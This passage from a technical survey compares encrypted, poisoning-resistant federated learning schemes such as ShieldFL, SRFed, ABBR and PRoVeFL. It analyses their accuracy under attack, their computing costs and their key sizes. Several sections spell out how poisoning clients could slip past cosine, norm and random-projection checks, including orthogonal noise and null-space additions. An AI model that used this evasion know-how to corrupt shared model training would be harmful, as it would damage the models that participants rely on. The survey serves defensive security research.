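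On the more uneven MNIST split, with 50% attackers, SRFed had a source accuracy of 70%. All the other methods fell to nearly 0 on that measure, but their overall accuracy stayed above 80%. Only about a tenth of the test images are 0s, so a model can misclassify all of them and lose only about ten points of overall accuracy. Reporting only overall accuracy could therefore make a completely successful targeted attack look mild. Qin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both test label flipping and measure its effect by overall accuracy, although their versions may affect more than one class.

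PBFL's failure in this test also shows the limits of a trusted gradient. A client that relabels one class still trains on correct labels for the other nine, so the cosine similarity between its update and the trusted gradient can easily be positive. FLTrust's rule reduces the weight of such a client without removing it, and when half the clients relabel the same class, their remaining weight is enough for the attack to succeed.

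SRFed did less well on the more uneven CIFAR-10 split. Its source accuracy was still the highest but fell steadily as the share of attackers grew.

In the second attack, the malicious clients added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every parameter. On MNIST, all the methods stayed above 90% accuracy with up to 20% attackers, but only SRFed and the median did with 30% or more. On CIFAR-10, most methods fell below 30% accuracy, while SRFed's accuracy stayed high. ShieldFL's poor result is surprising, because normalised noise is a weak attack and Zhu and colleagues found ShieldFL fairly steady against tampered models. Clients in SRFed send whole models instead of gradients, so Lu may have adapted ShieldFL in a way that changed its behaviour.

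SRFed groups clients, which can help with non-IID data because honest clients with unusual data can form their own group and avoid being dropped. But the server always drops the group whose members agree least, even when everyone is honest.

The rule also relies on malicious models being more scattered than honest ones. Lu argues that they are, which is certainly true of independent noise but false if the attackers coordinate. Suppose the server sorts the models into two groups, and 6 of the 20 clients send exactly the same poisoned model, far enough from the others to form its own group. That group has no scatter, so the server keeps it and drops the 14 honest clients.

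A more careful attacker can stay in the honest group because SRFed's scores miss any change at right angles to the global model. In a layer with 10,000 parameters, Lu's noise has a length of about 50 but typically changes the score by only about 0.5. A malicious client can subtract the part of the noise that causes this change, which restores the score it would have without the noise and leaves nearly all of the damage.

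### How far attackers can turn the average while passing both checks

Attacks such as Little Is Enough produce updates that are closer to the honest average than most honest updates are. Wu and colleagues point out that such an update may get a higher confidence score than updates from honest clients. It also passes the norm check if the attacker normalises it.

How much harm malicious updates can do in one round depends on the spread of the honest updates. Suppose all updates have length 1 and equal weights, and every honest update is at an angle $\varphi$ to the honest average. Suppose also that a share $p$ of the clients are malicious and all send the same update, which is also at the angle $\varphi$ to the honest average. Its cosine with that average is then the same as an honest update's.

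Each client, honest or not, then contributes $\cos\varphi$ along the honest direction. The sideways parts of the honest updates cancel, because they are deviations from their own average. The attackers' sideways parts all point the same way and add up to $p \sin\varphi$. The aggregate therefore turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta = p \tan\varphi.$$

This is the most the attackers can achieve without a lower cosine than the honest clients.

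| Honest clients' cosine with their average | 10% attackers | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3° | 6° | 8° | 11° |
| 0.6 | 8° | 15° | 22° | 28° |
| 0.3 | 18° | 32° | 44° | 52° |

Non-IID data therefore helps attackers in two ways. It makes honest clients look suspicious, so the server must accept lower cosines, and it makes honest updates cancel each other out, giving attackers more influence. When the honest clients agreed exactly with the trusted gradient, attackers making up 40% of clients could turn FLTrust's aggregate by at most 14.5 degrees. If the honest cosines are around 0.3, the limit is at least 52 degrees, because all clients have the same trust score and weighting by it has no effect.

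ShieldFL adds an obstacle for these attackers because they all send the same update. If one became the poisonous baseline, the rest would lose their weight too. In practice, honest clients' cosines vary, so an honest client will almost always have a lower cosine than the attackers and become the baseline instead.

The norm check still helps here, because without it the attackers could make the sideways part of their updates as long as they liked. Zhang and colleagues accept that some malicious updates will get past their filter, so they shorten the remaining updates before averaging them. This limits the damage from long updates but does nothing against these attackers, whose updates have the normal length.

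### Removing clients that look too good

Wu and colleagues try to catch such attackers with a second filter, which removes clients with suspiciously high weights. The server sorts the larger half of the weights. If one weight exceeds the next by more than $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of clients, the server discards every client above the gap. It then raises those clients' credit so that their weights stand out even more in the next round and the filter catches them again. Clients that fall below the threshold $\theta$ do not gain credit.

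This filter stops the decoy attack in its original form. With seven honest clients, one decoy and two attackers at 60 degrees to the previous aggregate, each attacker has a confidence of 0.157 and each honest client has 0.095. The gap of 0.062 is larger than $1/20$, so the server removes both attackers.

An attacker who knows the rule can adjust, though. At 50 degrees, the confidences are 0.142 and 0.099, the gap is below the limit, and the two attackers keep 28% of the weight. As they build up credit, they would have to move even closer, to within about 37 degrees, or take turns as the decoy. With many clients, the honest weights also form a nearly continuous range, so an attacker's weight can fall within it without creating a gap.

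In the abstract of their journal version, Wu and colleagues report high accuracy under diverse poisoning strategies and describe the scheme as a defence against conventional and adaptive attacks. According to the preprint, other researchers had introduced the adaptive attacks earlier and tailored some of them to a known aggregation rule. Such a tailored attack is a real test only if the attacker optimises it again for the new rule, including the credit scores and the gap filter, because an attack tailored to Krum, for example, may do very little against a scheme that works differently.

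Wu and colleagues at least designed their scheme with adaptive attackers in mind. In the other later tests, Qin and colleagues used optimised attacks aimed at other defences, while neither Lu nor Zhu and colleagues reported any attacks designed for the rules they proposed. These three tests all include ShieldFL, but none of their attacks exploits its poisonous baseline.

### Backdoors

Norm and direction checks are particularly weak against backdoors. Suppose a malicious client's update consists of an honest part of length 1 and a backdoor part at right angles to it, one third as long. After normalising, the update's cosine with the honest direction is 0.95, which is higher than that of most honest clients' updates on non-IID data.

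If 10% of clients send this update, each round moves the average by only 0.03 in the backdoor direction. In an ordinary poisoning attack, the honest clients' updates would counteract this movement, because the damage raises the error on their own data. But honest clients have no images with the trigger, so training on their data may not undo a backdoor. If nothing counteracts it, the movement adds up to more than three full-length updates after 100 rounds.

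Normalising at least stops the attacker from installing the backdoor in a single round by scaling up the update, so the attacker has to keep its clients in the training for longer. None of the studies by Qin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Lu measured how often a trigger works on the finished model. The closest measure is Lu's source accuracy, on which ShieldFL and PBFL did badly.

### How good the evidence is

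Much of the accuracy data probably comes from simulations without encryption. Qin and colleagues count 18 slow exponentiations per parameter and client in one round of ShieldFL. For their smallest model with 10 clients, that is about 39 hours of computation per round on a single processor core. They could hardly have trained ShieldFL to completion with encryption under eight attacks and several proportions of attackers. Lu timed fully encrypted training on MNIST without attackers, and ShieldFL took nearly 68 hours. At that rate, Lu's 44 combinations of data, attack and proportion of attackers would have taken about four months of machine time for ShieldFL alone. Zhu and colleagues cite the overhead of encryption as a reason for not using larger datasets, but don't state whether they encrypted the accuracy runs.

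Simulating the checks without encryption is reasonable for measuring how well a rule filters ordinary attacks, since encryption adds only small rounding errors. But a simulation can't reveal attacks on the encrypted protocol itself. For instance, a simulated BPFLH client computes its own absolute values correctly, so the experiment would never show that a real client can report false ones. It would also miss huge Paillier coordinates that pass a norm check because they wrap around the modulus.

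Every later comparison also comes from researchers proposing their own scheme, and that scheme always ranked at or near the top. The results may still be right, but the researchers chose the attacks, the data splits and the settings of the competing methods. ShieldFL looks fairly robust in Zhu and colleagues' tables but poor in Lu's figures.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' numbers are also unreliable. With a simple network on IID MNIST and 30% label flippers, plain averaging reaches 94.3% accuracy in one table and 74.3% in another, in what seems to be the same setting. On non-IID CIFAR-10 without attackers, its accuracy is 58.4% in one place and 60.6% in another. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, so a lead of two or three points over another defence may not mean much. The drop to 11% for plain averaging is far too large to be explained by such discrepancies.

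The models are small by current standards. Qin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Lu all trained image classifiers, the largest with 11.2 million parameters. They used standard benchmarks, which they divided among simulated clients, rather than records from real hospitals or phones. Zhu and colleagues list medical images and datasets with thousands of clients as future work.

Research on poisoning has moved on to language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence while fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on news articles and questions from the web. The attackers stay close to the current global model to avoid detection. The defence compares the updates of many clients at once and uses past checkpoints. It improves accuracy over existing defences by 1.21% and reduces perplexity, a measure of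 how poorly a model predicts text, by 13.34%, so accuracy alone would again have missed much of the difference. The server analyses readable updates, and this analysis would be much harder to run under encryption than a norm and a cosine because it is far more complicated.

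## What the checks cost in computing time and traffic

One round of ShieldFL takes about 40 hours of server time on a single processor core with ten clients and a small image classifier of 270,000 parameters. Later schemes take minutes, mostly because they encrypt less or pack many numbers into each ciphertext. Some published figures are too favourable because the researchers measured them with a key far too short to be secure.

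### One round of ShieldFL

Nearly all of Paillier's computing time goes into modular exponentiation, which means raising a number to a very large power and keeping only the remainder. Qin and colleagues count these operations for a model with $d$ parameters, $n$ clients and a Paillier modulus $N$ of $\kappa$ bits. The two servers together perform

$$18dn + 26n + 2d$$

exponentiations per round and send each other

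$$(12dn + 12n + 4d)\,\kappa$$

bits. With $d = 270{,}000$ and $n = 10$, this comes to 49.1 million exponentiations. Each takes 2.9 milliseconds on their machine with a 512-bit modulus, so the total is 39.6 hours. The work divides easily, and 32 cores could finish it in about 75 minutes. The traffic between the servers is 2.1 gigabytes. Each client also spends 26 minutes encrypting its update, by the same formulas, and uploads 35 megabytes.

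The protocol takes 18 exponentiations for every coordinate of each client's update. Each of the two direction comparisons takes six: four for partial decryptions, one to encrypt the mask and one to remove its effect. The norm check takes four, applying the client's weight takes one, and partly decrypting the aggregate for that client takes one.

The traffic formula, $12dn\kappa$ bits, looks too low. A Paillier ciphertext has $2\kappa$ bits, so the formula amounts to six ciphertexts per coordinate and client. In Wu and colleagues' description, server 1 sends two masked vectors and a partial decryption of each in every comparison, which makes four ciphertexts. Two comparisons need eight, and the norm check should need two more, for a total of ten. Adding the client's upload and two downloads gives 13, which matches Lu's count for the whole round. With ten ciphertexts per coordinate and client,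 the servers exchange 3.5 gigabytes.

### Packing many numbers into one ciphertext

In Wu and colleagues' example, with a ring dimension of 2,048 and a 56-bit modulus, one CKKS ciphertext takes up 28.7 kilobytes but holds thousands of numbers. The table applies these figures to one client's update.

| Encryption of 270,000 parameters | Ciphertexts | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|
| CKKS, 2,048 numbers per ciphertext | 132 | 3.8 MB |
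| CKKS, 1,024 numbers per ciphertext | 264 | 7.6 MB |
| CKKS, one number per ciphertext | 270,000 | 7.7 GB |
| Paillier, 512-bit modulus | 270,000 | 35 MB |
| Paillier, 3,072-bit modulus | 270,000 | 207 MB |

The first row uses the packing that Wu and colleagues describe, which gives wrong products, so only the second row is realistic. A secure version needs a larger ring dimension. Doubling it would halve the number of ciphertexts and double the size of each, so the upload would stay at 7.6 megabytes. Without packing, CKKS would be far worse than Paillier.

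Wu and colleagues explain their advantage over ShieldFL by noting that the ring dimension times $q$ is much smaller than $N^2$. But storage and traffic depend on how many digits the numbers have, rather than on their values. One of their ciphertexts is 37 times larger than a 3,072-bit Paillier ciphertext, and the saving comes entirely from packing many values into each ciphertext.

They also describe multiplying encrypted numbers as requiring effectively no communication, because server 1 does it alone. But server 1 still has to send masked results to server 2. For ten clients with 264 ciphertexts each, the norm checks take about 114 megabytes per round, and the direction comparisons take less than one. Adding the masked blocks together first would cut the total for all the checks to 1.3 megabytes.

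The checks also need less computation than ShieldFL. The norm check and the two comparisons together multiply each of a client's 264 blocks three times, so ten clients require 7,920 ciphertext multiplications, compared with ShieldFL's 49 million exponentiations. Even at 10 milliseconds each, the multiplications would take about 79 seconds.

Paillier also allows packing, which places several small numbers in one large plaintext with gaps between them. Packing would shorten the clients' uploads but wouldn't help with ShieldFL's checks, because the checks multiply each coordinate by a different mask, and multiplying a packed ciphertext scales all its numbers by the same factor.

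### Encrypting only the check

Qin and colleagues still use Paillier, but as little as possible. Their clients send masked updates, $g + r$, to server 1, and server 2 can generate the masks $r$ itself. A client therefore performs only additions and uploads 64 bits per parameter, or 2.2 megabytes for the small classifier.

The direction check needs no encryption, because both servers can read the trusted gradient. Suppose the update is (3, 4), the mask is (2, −1) and the trusted gradient is (1, 0). Server 1 computes the inner product of the masked update (5, 3) with the trusted gradient and gets 5. Server 2 does the same for the mask and gets 2. The difference, 3, divided by the update's length, 5, gives the cosine, 0.6.

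Aggregation works similarly. Server 2 sends the clients' weights and the weighted sum of the masks, and server 1 subtracts this sum from the weighted sum of the masked updates. Server 1 can therefore read the aggregate, which it cannot do in ShieldFL.

Only the norm check needs Paillier encryption, to compute the product of the masked update and the mask. This takes $dn + n$ exponentiations during the round, or 2.2 hours in the example. Server 2 also has to encrypt the masks, which takes another $2dn$ exponentiations, or 4.4 hours. It can do this before training because the masks don't depend on the clients' data.

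Offline preparation shortens the wait during a round, but the work still takes computing time. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments, it must either select the clients for every round in advance or prepare ten times as many masks as it will use.

### An 18-fold or a 500-fold gain?

By these formulas, the scheme needs 18 times fewer exponentiations than ShieldFL during a round, or six times fewer if preparation is included. Qin and colleagues report that it cuts computation by a factor of over 500, before any compression, and don't explain the difference. Their reported sixfold reduction in traffic does follow from the formulas.

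Short exponents probably explain much of it. The formulas count all exponentiations equally, but the time each one takes is roughly proportional to the length of its exponent. Server 1 raises encrypted masks to 64-bit exponents, which are the masked coordinates. In ShieldFL, 11 of the 18 exponentiations are partial decryptions, whose exponents are key shares of about 1,024 bits, and most of the others use 512-bit exponents. Adding up the exponent lengths gives a ratio of about 220.

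The remaining factor of more than two could come from differences in how the two schemes were programmed, so the figure of 500 is best read as a comparison of two programs on one machine.

### Random projection

The norm check still needs an exponentiation for every parameter. Qin and colleagues avoid this by replacing each update with a vector that has far fewer entries but nearly the same norm.

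The method is easiest to see with random signs. If each coordinate of the update (3, 4) is given a plus or minus sign by coin toss, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7 with equal probability. The squares of these sums average 25, which is the squared length of the update. One squared sum is an unreliable estimate of the squared length, but the average of $k$ squared sums, each with its own random signs, has a typical relative error of about $\sqrt{2/k}$.

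The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee. In the form that Qin and colleagues use, it says that for any two vectors $x$ and $y$ with $d$ coordinates and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a random linear map $f$ to $k$ coordinates satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2 \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{4 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

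Setting $y = 0$ gives the norm. For an error of at most 20% with 99% probability, $k = 331$ is enough. The number of parameters $d$ doesn't appear in the formula, so larger models allow stronger compression. Qin and colleagues use these settings:

| Model | Parameters $d$ | Compression ratio $k/d$ | Compressed length $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 million | 0.01 | 2,700 |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.2 million | 0.001 | 3,200 |
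| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 0.0001 | 1,120 |

Server 1 multiplies each masked update by a random $k \times d$ matrix $R$, and server 2 does the same to the masks before encrypting them. The norm check then runs on $k$ coordinates instead of $d$. The servers still use the full update for the inner product and the aggregate, so compression removes nothing from the model. An error in the norm changes a client's weight somewhat, but it can't turn a negative cosine into a positive one.

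Qin and colleagues report that compression cut computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and traffic between the servers by a factor of 17. With 40% attackers, accuracy stayed stable on all three models even at a compression ratio of 0.0001. For ResNet20, this ratio leaves 27 numbers per update and gives a typical error of 27% in the squared norm. A rough estimate of an update's length is evidently enough against the attacks they tested.

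Compression cuts the number of exponentiations by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but the computing time by a factor of only 25 to 35. Measurements by Qin and colleagues suggest that the projection takes most of the remaining time, although they call it negligible. They report $5 \times 10^{-5}$ milliseconds for an ordinary multiplication, and each client's projection takes $k \times d$ multiplications. With ten clients, the projection would take about six minutes for ResNet20 and 1.7 hours for ResNet18, compared with 78 seconds and 32 seconds for the remaining exponentiations. On these figures, compression makes the check 18 to 52 times faster, depending on the model, which fits the reported range fairly well. They point out that a graphics processor would help, but the projection matrix for ResNet18 has 12.5 billion entries and would fill 50 gigabytes at four bytes each.

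The reduction in traffic also has a limit. For ten clients, the formula gives server traffic of about $21d\kappa$ bits without compression and $1.2d\kappa$ bits at a compression ratio of 0.01, which is the reported 17-fold reduction. Of those $1.2d\kappa$ bits, $d\kappa$ are the weighted sum of the masks, which compressing the check further doesn't reduce.

### Hiding from the projection

An attacker who knows $R$ can evade the norm check completely. Because $R$ maps $d$ coordinates to $k$, it maps a $(d-k)$-dimensional space of vectors to zero, and the attacker can add any of these vectors to its update without changing the compressed copy.

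Suppose $R$ computes two signed sums, with signs (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, −, −), and the trusted gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). An honest update equal to this gradient has sums 1 and 1, which give the correct squared length of 1. The attacker adds (10, −10, 0, 0) and sends (10.5, −9.5, 0.5, −0.5). Both sums are still 1, and the inner product with the trusted gradient is still 1 because the added vector is at right angles to that gradient. The servers therefore compute a norm of 1 and a cosine of 1 and give the update full weight, although it is 14 times too long and its true cosine is 0.07.

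With a million parameters and a few thousand compressed coordinates, the attacker can choose almost freely what to add. This attack follows from the algebra and isn't a published result. The attackers in Qin and colleagues' experiments don't use $R$, so the stable accuracy isn't evidence about this case.

Without $R$, the attacker can't do this. The lemma holds for every vector chosen independently of the matrix, so an added vector would almost certainly show up in the compressed copy. Qin and colleagues have server 1 draw $R$ once before training and send it only to server 2. Security against poisoning therefore requires that neither server ever leak $R$. This is a stronger assumption than they acknowledge, since their threat model allows clients to collude with one server to learn other clients' gradients. Each client's weight also depends on $R$ and affects the aggregate that everyone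 receives, so clients might learn something about $R$ over many rounds.

The servers can close this gap by drawing a new matrix after all the clients have sent their updates. Qin and colleagues' scheme could then do much less of its preparation offline, because server 2 can't encrypt the compressed masks until it knows the matrix. For ResNet20, this would add about two and a half minutes of encryption to each round, plus the time to project the masks.

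### Projecting secret shares

Zhang and colleagues' framework, ABBR, uses random projection to support more demanding filters, such as Krum and FLAME, which compare every pair of clients. Each client splits its model into two random-looking shares that add up to the model, and sends one to each server. The servers can add shares without exchanging data, but they must exchange data for each multiplication. Comparing all pairs takes on the order of $n^2 d$ multiplications.

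Most ways of compressing data would add to the work of the checks, because they choose the projection matrix from the data. That matrix would have to stay secret too, and multiplying by it would take more work than the compression saved. A matrix of random signs doesn't depend on the data, so both servers can generate it openly from a shared seed instead of sending a huge matrix. Multiplying by +1 or −1 takes only addition and subtraction, so each server can project its shares without contacting the other.

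ABBR uses

$$k \ge \frac{4 + 2\eta}{\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3}\,\ln n,$$

where $\eta$ controls the probability that a distance is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, Zhang and colleagues get $k = 1{,}599$ for 10 clients and 2,332 for 32. (These values fit the formula with $n + 1$ in place of $n$, presumably because the current global model is projected too.) The guarantee applies to each pair separately. With ten clients there are dozens of distances, so an occasional one will be off by more than 10%.

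Zhang and colleagues compared ABBR with the same rules run privately on full-length models. With 32 clients and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, the private version of FLAME takes 14,840 seconds per round, or about four hours. ABBR cuts this to 133 seconds and reduces traffic between the servers from 17 terabytes to 3.7 gigabytes.

They report the setup and online phases separately. For this model, the setup phase is 84 to 161 times faster and the online phase 590 to 688 times faster, depending on the rule. Setup takes most of the time, so the whole computation is 111 to 196 times faster. The figure of 688, for a rule called FABA, is doubtful because FABA's online time with ABBR is exactly the same for all three model sizes they tested, while the other rules take longer with larger models. FABA's timing may leave out a step such as the final aggregation.

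An update that hides from the projection would defeat both of ABBR's defences, because ABBR also uses compressed models to decide which updates to shorten. But in the published algorithm the servers choose the seed after the clients have sent their models, which prevents the attack as long as the servers pick a new seed every round. Zhang and colleagues say ABBR could also compute exact norms on the full models and still be much faster than earlier methods. Exact norms would stop overlong updates even if the seed leaked.

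### SRFed and PRoVeFL

Lu estimates that training a small MNIST classifier with 20 clients for 100 rounds takes 28.7 hours with SRFed and 67.7 hours with ShieldFL. The table gives the time in seconds for each operation on one model. ESB-FL is an earlier scheme that also uses functional encryption but has no check for poisoning.

| Operation | SRFed | ShieldFL | ESB-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 28.4 | 18.9 | 2.5 |
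| Inner product | 9.0 | 30.2 | 56.6 |
| Separate decryption | none | 3.1 | none |

ESB-FL is slow because its decryption produces $g^m$, and the server has to search for the result $m$. SRFed puts the result in the exponent of $1 + N$, as Paillier does, so the server can compute it with a subtraction and a division. This makes encryption slower for SRFed's clients.

Lu presents the totals as averages over ten training runs, but they match these operation times almost exactly. For ShieldFL, three inner products and one decryption take 93.6 seconds. Over 20 clients and 100 rounds, this comes to 51.97 hours, Lu's figure for the aggregation phase. The totals for local training also fit if all three schemes spend the same 3.75 hours on the training itself. Lu probably calculated the totals from the operation times, or ran all the clients one after another.

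In a real deployment, the clients would work at the same time. Dividing their computing time by 20 brings the total to about 10 hours for SRFed and 54 for ShieldFL, so SRFed would reduce elapsed time by more than the reported 58%. But each SRFed client does more work than a ShieldFL client, which matters if the clients are phones.

Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also divide trust among several servers. They attribute the speed to CKKS packing and to decrypting masked intermediate results, which lets the servers perform steps that are slow under encryption, such as sorting, on the decrypted values. ELSA's filter limits only the length of each update. The comparisons don't include ShieldFL, so they don't show how PRoVeFL's speed compares with that of the other schemes.

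### The key is too short

Anyone who can factor the Paillier modulus $N$ can compute the secret key. Qin and colleagues ran their experiments with a 512-bit modulus, and researchers first factored an RSA number of that size in 1999. Even 1,024-bit keys are no longer safe against well-resourced attackers. Wu and colleagues give 3,072 bits as the modulus size for 128-bit security, which matches the recommendation of the US standards institute NIST.

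A short key is acceptable for comparing two Paillier schemes, but not for judging whether either is practical. Lengthening the key from 512 to 3,072 bits makes the numbers and the exponents six times longer. An exponentiation then takes $6^3 = 216$ times as long with schoolbook multiplication, and about 100 times as long with faster methods. The table applies these factors to the small classifier with ten clients, on one processor core.

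| Exponentiations in one round | 512-bit modulus | 3,072-bit modulus (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldFL | 40 hours | 6 to 12 months |
| Qin et al., no compression | 2.2 hours | 9 to 20 days |
| Qin et al., ratio 0.01 | 78 seconds | 2 to 5 hours |
| Qin et al., ratio 0.01, offline preparation | 157 seconds | 4 to 10 hours |

The estimates of computing time during the round are too high for Qin and colleagues' scheme, because its exponents stay short when the key grows. With compression, the scheme would probably take a few minutes. The offline preparation doesn't benefit from short exponents, so it would take up most of the computing time. Better software would speed up all the schemes, since 2.9 milliseconds is slow for numbers of this size. ShieldFL would still be impractical, and its servers would exchange about 21 gigabytes per round instead of 3.5.

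Lu doesn't state a key size, so SRFed's timings may have the same problem. Those for ABBR's filtering don't depend on a Paillier key.

### The schemes side by side

The figures in this table come from different models, machines and key sizes, so only large differences are meaningful. "Small classifier" refers to a model with 270,000 parameters trained by ten clients.

| Scheme | Trust assumption | What leaks | Reference needed | Cost per round |
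|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldFL | Neither server colludes with the other or with a client | Differences between updates, to server 2 | Previous aggregate, then the poisonous baseline | Small classifier, 512-bit key: 40 core-hours, 2 to 3.5 GB between servers |
| PBFL | Two non-colluding servers; no leak of the clients' common key | The model, to the server | Gradient from trusted data | No comparable timing; may need bootstrapping |
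| Wu and colleagues | Servers don't collude; server 1 doesn't collude with a client | Each client's cosines, to server 1 | Previous aggregate, then the poisonous baseline | Small classifier: 7,920 ciphertext multiplications, about 115 MB between servers |
| Qin and colleagues | Two non-colluding servers that keep the projection matrix secret | Norms and cosines, to server 2; the model, to both | Gradient from trusted data | Small classifier, 512-bit key, ratio 0.01: about 7 minutes online, 21 MB between servers |
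| ABBR | Two non-colluding servers | Which clients pass, and how far the servers shorten each update | None for pairwise rules | 11 million parameters, 32 clients, FLAME: 133 seconds, 3.7 GB |
| SRFed | One server that doesn't collude with clients | One score per layer for each client, and approximately the model | Current global model | MNIST classifier, 20 clients: 17 minutes with the clients' time added up |
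| PRoVeFL | At least one honest server | Scores times a secret number; small update values through the commitments | Depends on the rule | Up to 10 times faster than ELSA |
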